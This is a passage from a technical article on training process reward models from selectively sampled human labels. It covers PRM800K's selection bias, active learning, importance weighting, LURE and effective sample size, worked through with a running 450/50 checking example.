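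An overestimated error rate compounds across segments, but the effect cancels when comparing responses with the same number of segments. It doesn't cancel when one response is longer. If the model learns an error rate of 5% per segment when the true rate is 2%, each extra segment multiplies the score by a further 0.95/0.98, and 20 extra segments reduce it to 54% of what it should be. Wrong labels on unchecked segments don't cancel even between responses of equal length, and they can reverse a preference. If a checker finds one error in one report and nobody checks another that has two errors, the unchecked report looks better.

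Agrawal and colleagues tested a pairwise loss that compares steps that follow the same earlier steps. They started with a reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team that approved 69% of wrong steps on a benchmark. Further training on 12,000 pairs cut this to 61%, while training with single labels on 132,000 examples cut it only to 67%. Their full method, which adds harder wrong steps and trains on easier pairs first, cut it to 47%. But the share of correct steps that the model rejected rose from about 4% to about 13%.

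### PRM800K and its convincing mistakes

PRM800K is the best-documented early dataset of selected outputs that people labelled to train a reward model. To avoid paying people to mark obvious mistakes, Lightman and colleagues (2023) generated many solutions to each problem and showed labellers mainly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had a wrong final answer but were rated highly by their best reward model at the time. Labellers stopped at the first wrong step. The team collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds.

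| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 made up about 5% of the data and used a different procedure, in which labellers judged several alternatives for each step. In phase 2, selection made correct solutions rare, but most individual steps were still correct because a wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first mistake.

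Lightman and colleagues warned that their strategy had "heavily biased the dataset towards wrong-answer solutions". They considered this bias a problem for training a model to judge whole solutions, so they trained that model on 100 random solutions per problem instead. Adding random solutions to the PRM800K ones didn't improve the model. They trained the model that judged steps on the selected data without weighting it.

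The selection wasn't ignorable either, because it used the answer key, which the reward model isn't given. If every selected solution had a wrong answer, any solution that was correct up to its last step would have to go wrong there. A model could then learn to give last steps low scores regardless of their content. The solutions that ended correctly should weaken this pattern, and the one relevant observation is of the opposite bias. Lightman and colleagues found that their large model was slightly too likely to rate steps as correct.

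Agrawal and colleagues attribute this tendency to approve wrong steps partly to the large share of correct steps in datasets like PRM800K, but their measurements don't establish this. As Kamoi and colleagues note, the Qwen model that they started from was trained on machine-made labels, not on PRM800K. Even a well-calibrated model will approve many wrong steps at a 50% cut-off if errors are rare and hard to detect.

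Human labels were too expensive for Lightman and colleagues to test their selection strategy at full scale, so they ran a smaller experiment in which the large reward model supplied the labels. A small model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. The 20% kept the data from being too biased towards wrong answers, but they weren't a random sample, unlike the 50 unflagged checks in the 450/50 design.

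The team compared how fast performance rose with the amount of data and estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The largest selected dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Their best explanation was that choosing 200 of the 1,000 solutions in the pool left too little variety. They also tried retraining the small model that selected solutions as labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better.

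These results show that training on unweighted selected labels can produce a useful reward model. But the team judged each model only by whether it picked solutions with correct answers. That test depends on how the model ranks solutions to the same problem, so it would not detect a shift that changed all their scores equally.

### Training only on uncertain solutions

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects solutions by the reward model's uncertainty. Its method, ActPRM, gives the model several prediction heads, small output layers that each make a separate judgment. A step counts as uncertain if the average prediction is less than 95% confident either way, or if the heads disagree by more than a small amount. If any step up to the first predicted error is uncertain, a stronger AI model, QwQ-32B, labels the solution and the reward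 model trains on it. The method skips all other solutions and does not weight the selected ones to correct for this.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench with half the labels, matching a model trained on all of them. At that budget, it scored 3.3% higher than random selection. The team chose the thresholds using results on the same benchmark, but most other settings they tried also beat random selection.

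They then applied the method to a pool of about 1.06 million solutions and kept 563,000. To check that the gain came from selection and not from the quality of the pool, they trained one model on 256,000 of the kept solutions and another on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The first model did consistently better. Its training loss was also higher, which suggests that the selected solutions were harder.

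This result may not apply to human checks of risky segments. ActPRM kept about half of the pool, while the running example flags only a tenth. ActPRM's labels also came from a single AI model, which probably makes more consistent judgments than a group of people.

A more recent study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent gain from selecting pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a rule that first picks the prompts where the policy is least certain, and then the pairs that differ most in quality by the policy's own estimate. Each training cycle took about 20 times as long with the rule. The rule did help one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The study tested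 only one selection rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it limits how far ActPRM's result generalises but doesn't contradict it.

### When difficult examples do harm

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult examples can make preference training worse. They trained models on half of the preference data, measured the models' loss on the other half, and counted high-loss pairs as difficult. Across four language models, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. Dropping the harder half of one dataset raised one model's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9%, although part of the gain came from longer answers.

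This seems to conflict with ActPRM, where harder examples were more useful. Label noise is one possible reason. A pair with the wrong label will usually have a high loss, so selecting difficult examples also selects labelling mistakes. ActPRM measures uncertainty before anyone has labelled the solution, so its selection doesn't favour mislabelled examples in the same way.

Gao, Li and colleagues doubt that noise is the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. That test is weak, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. More convincingly, win rates rose by less than one percentage point when they reversed only the labels that a separate reward model flagged as mistaken.

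They think the main cause is that some examples are too hard for the model to learn from. A 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. Today's leading models are probably much larger, so difficult examples may harm them less, but the study didn't test this. It also covers only DPO, not reward model training.

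The two studies also use different selection criteria, and a risk score uses a third. A segment is uncertain if the model can't predict the verdict, difficult if the model predicts it badly, and high-risk if the segment is likely to be wrong. These categories can overlap. A flagged segment with a 30% chance of being wrong would count as uncertain under ActPRM's 95% rule, and an unflagged one with a 2% chance would not. But ActPRM would skip a segment that is 99% likely to be wrong, even though it would be at the top of a risk ranking. A checker who reads that segment will probably find an error, but the label will teach the reward model little because the model already predicts it.

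So ActPRM's result supports training on flagged segments more strongly when the risk score picks out close calls than when it picks out obvious errors. Gao, Li and colleagues' result is a reason for caution in cases where even the checkers struggle.

### Whether benchmarks would show false alarms

A reward model trained on risky segments may raise false alarms on ordinary text. ProcessBench can partly detect this. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, so a model that criticises everything scores badly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses this measure, counting a step as wrong if its predicted chance of being valid is below 50%.

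But the solutions in ProcessBench are unlike ordinary text. Most of the problems are at competition level, and Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Experts checked the steps and found an error in 65% of the solutions. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of the solutions they sent for checking, mostly because the experts couldn't agree.

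The solutions are short too, averaging about seven steps. A model that raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps would accept about 70% of flawless seven-step solutions, but only 13% of flawless 40-segment reports. If it also caught 80% of errors, it would raise 144 correct alarms and 441 false ones among the 9,000 unflagged segments in the running example.

A uniform shift in a reward model's scores wouldn't affect results when the cut-off is chosen to maximise F1, because the best cut-off would shift by the same amount. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off this way, using the grade-school problems, for reward models whose scores weren't probabilities. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) follows a similar protocol on a benchmark with images, with one cut-off per model.

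*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) comes closer to a direct test. Most of its 6,216 cases are correct PRM800K solutions into which GPT-4o inserted errors, but 165 are alternative solutions with no errors. Reward models averaged 95.3 on these, and one trained on PRM800K scored 93.6. This is some evidence that training on convincing mistakes doesn't cause widespread false alarms, at least in mathematics. However, a model that approved everything would also do well on these cases, and they are worked solutions, not routine claims in a report.

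A developer could test for false alarms directly by having people label a random sample of unflagged segments, keeping those labels out of training, and scoring the segments with the reward model at a fixed cut-off. Fifty segments would be too few for a reliable answer. About 49 would be correct, and a model with a 5% false alarm rate would have about an 8% chance of raising no alarms on those 49.

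## The importance-weighted training loss and its variance

A developer who stored each label's selection probability, which is the chance that its segment had of reaching a checker, can correct the training loss by dividing each label's loss by that probability. Labels from rarely checked segments then count for more, and on average the result equals the loss over all segments. The result from a single sample can still be far from that average, especially when a few labels represent most of the output.

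### Dividing each loss by its selection probability

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the cross-entropy loss on segment $i$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. If checkers could read all $N$ segments, the developer would minimise

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Let $S_i$ be 1 if somebody checks segment $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that $S_i=1$. The importance-weighted loss is

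$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Unchecked segments add zero, so the developer can compute this from the labels alone. Over repeated draws of the sample, $S_i$ averages $\pi_i$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_w(\theta)\big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{E}[S_i]}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i(\theta)=L(\theta).$$

This requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero and to equal the probability the software actually used. It also requires that $\theta$ not depend on the labels. After training, the model fits the labels it was trained on better than new ones, and the weights don't correct for that. The derivation doesn't require ignorable selection.

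Machine learning papers usually write the weight as a ratio of two distributions. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give a version from Zadrozny (2004):

$$w(x)=\frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=1\mid x)}.$$

Here the weight depends only on the model's input $x$, so this version requires ignorable selection. In the 450/50 design, checkers see 5% of all segments, so the weight is 0.05/0.45 = 0.11 for a flagged segment and 0.05 × 180 = 9 for an unflagged one. The weights $1/\pi_i$ are 20 times as large, at 2.22 and 180. On either scale, one unflagged label counts as much as 81 flagged ones.

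With these weights, the 450 flagged labels count as 1,000 segments and the 50 unflagged labels as 9,000, which are the true sizes of the two groups. The 135 errors among the flagged labels count as 300, and the one expected unflagged error counts as 180. The weighted error rate is therefore 480/10,000, or 4.8%. A reward model that can't distinguish the groups would learn this rate on average, instead of the 27.2% it would learn without weights.

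Survey statisticians have used such weights since a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The weights reached machine learning partly through active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. Sugiyama (2006) and Bach (2007) used them there in limited settings, and *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) turned them into a general method. Its algorithm receives unlabelled examples one at a time. It sets a probability $p_t$ for each example, based on that example and the labels so far, and requests its label with that probability. It stores each new label with the weight $1/p_t$, then picks the candidate model with the lowest weighted loss.

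To weight a pairwise loss, the developer needs the probability that each pair enters the data. If a checker corrects one claim and the developer pairs the two versions of the report, this is the claim's selection probability. But if the developer builds pairs from segments that checkers judged separately, it is the probability that both segments were sampled. In the 450/50 design, this is about 20% for a given pair of flagged segments and about 1 in 33,000 for a given pair of unflagged segments. The weights for these two kinds of pairs therefore differ by a factor of nearly 6,700, compared with 81 for single segments.

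### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Developers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\tilde L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\ell_i(\theta)/\pi_i}{\sum_i S_i/\pi_i}.$$

In the 450/50 design the two versions are identical, because the weights always sum to 10,000. They differ if the software decides at random, separately for each segment, whether to check it, as in the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues. The number of unflagged checks would then average 50 but could easily be 60. With 60, the weights would sum to 11,800, and a model with a loss of exactly 1 on every segment would get an estimated loss of 1.18 without normalising and 1 with it.

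The normalised loss is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is slightly biased. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that this bias is typically inversely proportional to the sample size, so it is negligible next to the random error in large samples but not always in small ones.

For a fixed set of labels, normalising doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, since the sum of the weights doesn't depend on $\theta$. Normalising matters more when a developer does it within small batches. About 43% of random eight-label batches from the 450/50 design contain no unflagged segment. In those batches the flagged labels get all the weight, although across the whole dataset they should get a tenth. Dividing every batch's loss by the same constant avoids this, but the few batches with several unflagged labels then produce very large updates.

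### Checks drawn one at a time

The 450/50 design fixes both quotas in advance, so the selection probabilities of 0.45 and 1/180 already account for checking each segment at most once. The calculation is harder when software picks segments one by one and updates the risk scores as verdicts come in, because each pick removes a segment from the pool and changes the probabilities for all the others. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that dividing each loss by the segment's selection probability at that draw then gives a biased estimate, even with unlimited data.

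Their solution starts from what the developer knows before draw $m$. The losses of the first $m-1$ segments are known, and only the total over the remaining segments needs an estimate. If $i_t$ is the segment drawn at step $t$, and $q_m$ is the chance that the software had of picking segment $i_m$ at step $m$, then

$$a_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}+\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N\,q_m}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool. A plain average of $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is also unbiased, but it gives early draws too much influence, because their losses appear in every later term. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine the terms so that the expected weight is 1 at every position. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

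$$\hat L_{\text{LURE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}v_m\,\ell_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Every weight is 1 if the software picks segments uniformly at random. The same is true if checkers eventually read the whole pool, because nothing is then left to estimate.

Suppose the software in the running example makes 500 draws, each with a 90% chance of taking a random flagged segment and a 10% chance of taking a random unflagged one. At the first draw, a flagged segment gets a weight of 0.16 and an unflagged one 8.6. By the last draw, only about 550 flagged segments remain, so each is more likely to be picked next and its weight falls to 0.06. The unflagged weight rises to 9.4. Over all 500 draws, the weights average close to 0.11 and 9, as in the 450/50 design.

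### Segments that no checker can reach

Farquhar and colleagues also give a formula for what is lost when the selection rule ignores some segments entirely. If $I$ is the set of segments with no chance of selection, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L_{\text{LURE}}\big]=L(\theta)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in I}\ell_i(\theta).$$

So the estimate leaves out the losses of those segments. The error rate is the average loss when each wrong segment has a loss of 1 and each correct segment has a loss of 0. Under the flagged-only design, the 180 unflagged errors drop out, and the estimate averages 4.8% − 1.8% = 3.0%. Counting the flagged errors directly gives the same result. Each flagged segment has a 50% chance of being checked and a weight of 2, so the 150 errors that checkers find on average count as 300 out of 10,000.

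Normalising doesn't solve the problem. The weights now sum to only 1,000, so the normalised error rate is 30%, which is correct only if unflagged segments are wrong as often as flagged ones. The unnormalised estimate is correct only if unflagged segments are never wrong.

Weighting helps training even less. All 500 labels have the same weight, so weighting doubles the total loss on them and leaves the best model unchanged. Unequal weights would only make some flagged segments count more than others. No choice of weights can fix the flagged-only design, because the loss has no term for unflagged segments.

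Farquhar and colleagues accept that the missing part is sometimes small enough to ignore, but in the running example it contains 180 of the 480 errors (37.5%). They suggest two ways to give every segment some chance of being checked. The software can sample segments using probabilities computed from the risk scores with a softmax function, instead of taking the highest-scoring segments. Or it can pick uniformly at random from the whole pool with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.11$, the second rule gives about 450 flagged and 50 unflagged checks.

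Recent work still uses this kind of mixing. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) add a small uniform share to their selection rule and prove a variance bound that is inversely proportional to the smallest selection probability. Halving the chance of checking an unflagged segment therefore doubles the bound. For the one-at-a-time version of the running example, the bound limits the standard error of the plain LURE estimate to 3.0 percentage points.

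### How much the weighted estimate varies

The actual standard error of the 450/50 design is smaller than that bound but still large, because each unflagged error that a checker finds counts as 180 errors and raises the estimated error rate by 1.8 points. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains no unflagged errors, in which case the estimate is about 3.0%, the same as under the flagged-only design. There is a 37% chance of one error (an estimate of about 4.8%), a 19% chance of two (6.6%), and an 8% chance of three or more (at least 8.4%).

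To find the variance, add up each group's share of the output squared, times the variance of one verdict in that group, divided by the number of checks:

$$\frac{0.1^2\times0.3\times0.7}{450}+\frac{0.9^2\times0.02\times0.98}{50}=0.0000047+0.0003175.$$

The square root is 0.018, so the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, ignoring a small correction for sampling without replacement. Checking 500 segments at random would give a standard error of 0.96 points. The 450/50 design is therefore only about as precise as 142 random checks. Nearly 99% of its variance comes from the 50 unflagged labels, so checking more flagged segments would hardly reduce it.

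The training loss depends just as heavily on those few labels. If a reward model predicts the true rates, 30% for flagged segments and 2% for unflagged ones, a single unflagged error adds 0.070 to the weighted loss, while all 135 flagged errors together add 0.036. A checker who marks one correct unflagged segment as wrong therefore adds about twice as much to the loss as all the real flagged errors combined.

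### What effective sample size measures

The usual summary of unequal weights is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{450\times2.22^2+50\times180^2}\approx 62.$$

This is close to the number of unflagged labels, because the 450 flagged ones have so little weight.

The effective sample size is the number of random draws from the target distribution that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. That number depends on what the developer is estimating, but the formula uses only the weights. Elvira and colleagues trace the formula to work by Kong in 1992 and show that deriving it takes several rough approximations. The formula's result never exceeds the number of labels, so it can't show that a selection rule does better than random sampling, even though good rules do.

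The table below shows the difference in the running example. Its last column gives the number of random checks needed to estimate the error rate with the same standard error.

| Checks (flagged/unflagged) | Errors found, on average | Effective sample size | Standard error, points | Equivalent random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450/50 | 136 | 62 | 1.8 | 142 |
| 250/250 | 80 | 305 | 0.85 | 636 |
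| 133/367 | 47 | 438 | 0.77 | 774 |
| 50/450 | 24 | 500 | 0.88 | 591 |
| 500 at random | 24 | 500 | 0.96 | 500 |

A 250/250 split has an effective size of only 305 but gives a more precise estimate than 500 random checks, because the heavily weighted labels come from unflagged segments, where verdicts hardly vary. If 98% of unflagged segments are correct, a modest sample can estimate their error rate to within a small margin. The effective-size formula would be accurate for properties unrelated to risk, such as whether a claim names a person. For these, the 250/250 split is equivalent to about 305 random checks, and the 450/50 design to about 62.

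Equal weights can also make the effective sample size high when part of the output has no labels. The flagged-only design has an effective sample size of 500, the highest possible, but no labels from 90% of the output. The measure can also mislead when a developer applies the weights by copying unflagged labels many times instead of multiplying their losses. All the weights in the copied dataset are equal, so its effective sample size equals its total number of labels, even though only 50 of the unflagged labels are different.

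The 133/367 split in the table comes from Neyman allocation, a rule in survey statistics. It assigns checks to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which minimises the standard error for a given budget. In the running example, it makes a flagged segment 3.3 times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one, compared with 81 times under the 450/50 design. A manager who wants to catch errors may still prefer 450/50, since it finds nearly three times as many errors as the Neyman split.

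Tests on language models suggest caution about extreme selection probabilities. LURE and uniform random sampling are both unbiased, so LURE can only do better by having lower variance (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested LURE on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, using a weaker model's uncertainty to choose which of a stronger model's answers to check. With 100 labels, LURE did not beat uniform sampling on any benchmark with either of the two uncertainty measures they tried. Their explanation is that the weaker model was often confident about questions on which the stronger model was uncertain. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, and when one was, its large weight dominated the estimate.

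They did better by sorting questions into five groups by uncertainty and sampling at random within each, as the 450/50 design does. With 70 labels, this cut the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. But their allocation is much closer to uniform than any rule a developer would use to find errors. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so before rounding no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as another.

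### Guarantees for a model trained with weights

The variance calculations so far apply to one fixed model. Training compares many candidate models on the same labels, and it can select a model whose weighted loss is below its true loss by chance. Learning theory bounds the gap between the two losses.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every example has at least a probability $p_{\min}$ of being labelled, their method needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning. With a minimum of 1/180, that factor is 64,800. Even for a single candidate model, the underlying bound on the error in the weighted loss over the 10,000 segments is 4.9 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative because the theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

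Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give a much tighter bound, based on the average squared weight. They scale the weights to average 1 and call their second moment $d_2$:

$$d_2=\mathbb{E}[w^2]=0.9\times0.11^2+0.1\times9^2\approx8.1.$$

Dividing the 500 labels by $d_2$ gives the effective sample size of 62. Let $R$ be a model's true loss, $\hat R_w$ its weighted loss on $n$ independent draws, and $M$ the largest weight. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed model, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

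$$R\le\hat R_w+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $M=9$, $n=500$ and $\delta=0.05$, the true loss could exceed the weighted loss by up to 0.35. For 500 random checks, where $M$ and $d_2$ are both 1, this margin is 0.11. If the model is chosen from 1,000 candidates, the theorem adds $\log(1000)$ to each $\log(1/\delta)$, and the 0.35 margin grows to 0.69. The bound shows how the margin depends on the weights, but it is far too loose to certify a reward model trained on 500 labels.

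Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error, which shows that the dependence on $d_2$ is real. If the candidates include a model that is wrong on everything, there is some fixed positive probability that at least one candidate's weighted loss is off by $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/(4n)}$ or more, which is 0.06 here. The bound assumes independent draws. Fixing the number of checks in each group, as the 450/50 design does, removes the error for a model that is wrong on everything, because the weights then always have the same sum.

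The weights can be unbounded if selection probabilities fall smoothly towards zero instead of taking two values. Cortes and colleagues show that learning can still succeed if the average squared weight is finite, though their guarantee improves more slowly with data than it does for bounded weights. In their simulations, the training points were less spread out than the target distribution. When the training spread was 0.75 of the target's, the average squared weight was finite and weighted training worked well. At 0.3, it was infinite, and the learned model still had an error rate near 50% with 5,000 training points. A few points far from the centre had huge weights and determined which model was chosen.

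Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a set of candidate models that still look good and setting $p_t$ to the largest difference between any two candidates' losses on the new example. An example gets a low probability, and thus a large weight, only if the candidates have almost the same loss on it. The large weight then multiplies a small difference, so no single label can determine which of two candidates is chosen.

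A risk score does not provide this protection. Suppose one candidate predicts a 2% error rate for an unflagged segment and another predicts 5%. If the segment turns out to be wrong, their losses differ by 0.92. With predictions limited to between 1% and 99% and the loss rescaled to a maximum of 1, the difference is 0.2, so the algorithm would check this segment with a probability of at least 20%. The 450/50 design checks it with a probability of 0.6%, and its label could then decide which candidate is chosen.

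### Capping, mixing and flattening the weights

If the weights are too extreme, a developer can make them more equal and accept some bias. Kimura and Hino describe the full weights as unbiased but unstable in small samples, and compare two alternatives. Flattening, from Shimodaira (2000), raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Mixing, from Yamada and colleagues, replaces $w$ with $w/(1-\lambda+\lambda w)$, which cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. Truncation, a third option, caps every weight at some maximum. Ackermann and colleagues mention flattening and mixing as options for training language-model reward models.

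The table applies each to the 450/50 design and normalises the results. The cap is half the original unflagged weight of 180.

| Weights | Unflagged weight relative to flagged | Effective sample size | Error rate, on average | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 81 | 62 | 4.8% | 1.8 |
| Capped at 90 | 40.5 | 74 | 7.1% | 1.7 |
| Mixed, $\lambda=0.1$ | 41 | 74 | 7.0% | 1.7 |
| Square root | 9 | 180 | 16% | 1.5 |
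| None | 1 | 500 | 27.2% | 2.0 |

Square-root weights nearly triple the effective sample size but give flagged segments half the total weight instead of a tenth. The estimated error rate is then 16%, more than three times the true rate. The standard error falls by only about 0.3 points, far too little to justify this bias when estimating the error rate.

Removing the weights altogether even makes the estimate slightly more variable, because it then depends mostly on flagged segments, whose verdicts vary more. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point in general. When a selection rule favours segments with high losses, those segments get low weights, and the weighted estimate can have less variance than the unweighted one. (In their own training experiments, the same weights helped a linear regression but not neural networks.)

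Flattening the weights makes more sense when what the developer wants to learn is similar in flagged and unflagged text. Suppose half the segments in each group have some property. Square-root weights would reduce the standard error of the estimated share from 6.4 to 3.7 percentage points without causing bias. A reward model learns many relations at once, and some may be the same in both groups while others differ, so neither case fits it exactly.

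Cortes and colleagues tested some of these remedies on their simulated data. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the model worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. They also sorted examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave each example its group's average weight. With the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, the model learned faster than with full weights. The 450/50 design has only two different weights, so this method would either leave both unchanged or give every example the same weight.

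Cross-validation is also a natural way to choose a cap or a flattening power, but it needs the same scarce labels. Kimura and Hino explain that the validation losses need importance weights too, or validation will favour models that do well on the selected mix. With five folds, each fold of the 450/50 data would hold only 10 labelled unflagged segments, and there is an 82% chance that all 10 segments are correct. A fold with no unflagged errors favours a model that predicts unflagged segments are never wrong.

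### When developers must estimate the probabilities

All of this assumes that the developer knows the selection probabilities. If nobody recorded them, the developer has to estimate them from the remaining data, and a small error in a small probability can change the weight substantially. Suppose the true chance of checking an unflagged segment is 1 in 180, or 0.56%, but the developer estimates it as 1 in 120, or 0.83%. The unflagged weight falls from 180 to 120, and the normalised error rate rises from 4.8% to 6.0%.

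A more serious problem arises when the data used for the estimate don't explain the selection. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this in a study of whether AI models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and tested whether the model gave the correct new answer. Some evaluations of this kind include only problems the model originally solved. Pan and Pan scored every problem, so they could compare the selected sample with the full set.

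Their largest test ran GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems. The model responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of all the problems, but in 58.1% of the 515 it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 points. To try to remove the gap, they estimated the chance that the model would solve each problem from the number of steps they could edit, then weighted each solved problem by the inverse of that chance.

| Estimate from | Share responding correctly | Gap removed |
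|---|---|---|
| Solved problems, no weights | 58.1% | – |
| Weights from a logistic regression | 56.4% | 23% |
| Weights from the solve rate at each number of steps | 55.5% | 34% |
| All problems | 50.7% | 100% |

Most of the gap remained because solved and unsolved problems differed even when they had the same number of steps. Among problems with eight editable steps, for example, the model responded correctly to the change in 50% of those it had solved and 41.5% of the whole group. Weights based on the number of steps can't correct for this, just as weights built from the ECG alone made no difference in the simulation by Schubert and colleagues.

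Pan and Pan studied how to measure a model's behaviour, with correct answers as the selection rule. Their study did not involve human checks or reward model training. But a developer who tries to reconstruct lost selection probabilities from, say, a segment's length and topic could run into the same problem. The effective sample size would not reveal it. In Pan and Pan's data, it was 472 out of 515 with the logistic weights, and the largest weight was only 3.8. Capping or flattening the weights couldn't have helped, because the remaining error came from bias, not variance.

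## When theory says a fitted model needs the weights

Estimating an error rate can require weights because the rate depends on the mix of segments. Fitting a reward model may not require them if the model can represent the right probability for every kind of segment, since a model that gives those probabilities is right for any mix.

### Well-specified and misspecified models

A model family is *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of an error for every input, and *misspecified* otherwise. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, if selection is ignorable, this distinction determines the best weights in large samples. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which minimises the cross-entropy loss with all labels weighted equally, is best for a well-specified model, while the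 importance weights are best for a misspecified one.

Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a course on transfer learning, give a short derivation of the well-specified case. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that give the true probabilities. For any other parameters $\theta$ and any input $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0.$$

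The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative. So $\theta^*$ has the lowest expected loss at each $x$, and therefore for any mix of inputs. In a misspecified family, parameters that fit flagged segments well may fit unflagged ones poorly, so how well the model fits each kind depends on the training mix.

### A straight line through a curved relation

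Suppose the segments in the running example have only four possible risk scores, and the reward model takes only the score as input. The developer spreads the checks in the 450/50 design evenly over the scores in each group, then fits a straight line to the labels by least squares. The table shows the fitted lines, ignoring sampling error.

| Risk score | Segments | True error rate | Line without weights | Line with weights |
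|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 1% | −9.4% | −1.6% |
| 0.3 | 4,500 | 3% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 20% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 40% | 36.3% | 30.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 4.8% | −0.2% | 4.8% |

Weighting corrects the average exactly and cuts the typical (root-mean-square) error over all segments from 7.1 to 3.6 percentage points. But a straight line can't follow a curved relationship, even with weighting. The weighted line is almost 10 points too low for the riskiest segments, where it fits worse than the unweighted line. A developer who mainly wants to score risky segments might reasonably prefer the unweighted line.

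Under the flagged-only design, the line passes through the two flagged rates regardless of the weights. It predicts error rates of −40% and −20% for the unflagged segments.

Logistic regression can remove the problem because it fits a straight line to the log-odds instead, which happens to suit the four rates well. In the 450/50 design, its estimates are within 0.6 points of the true rate at every score, with or without weights.

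Sampling error also affects which weights are best. Shimodaira found that for moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between equal weights and full importance weights, and proposed choosing them with an information criterion, an estimate of the model's loss on new data. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) applies the same compromise to least squares by making the importance weights more equal. In the straight-line example, once sampling error is included, full weights do slightly better than square-root weights with 500 labels (typical errors of 4.2 and 4.4 points) and slightly worse with 100 labels (5.8 and 5.7 points).

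### The price of weights that a model doesn't need

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended Shimodaira's result from large samples to finite ones, and from weighted fits to all methods. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, they proved that unweighted maximum likelihood is *minimax optimal* for well-specified models, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

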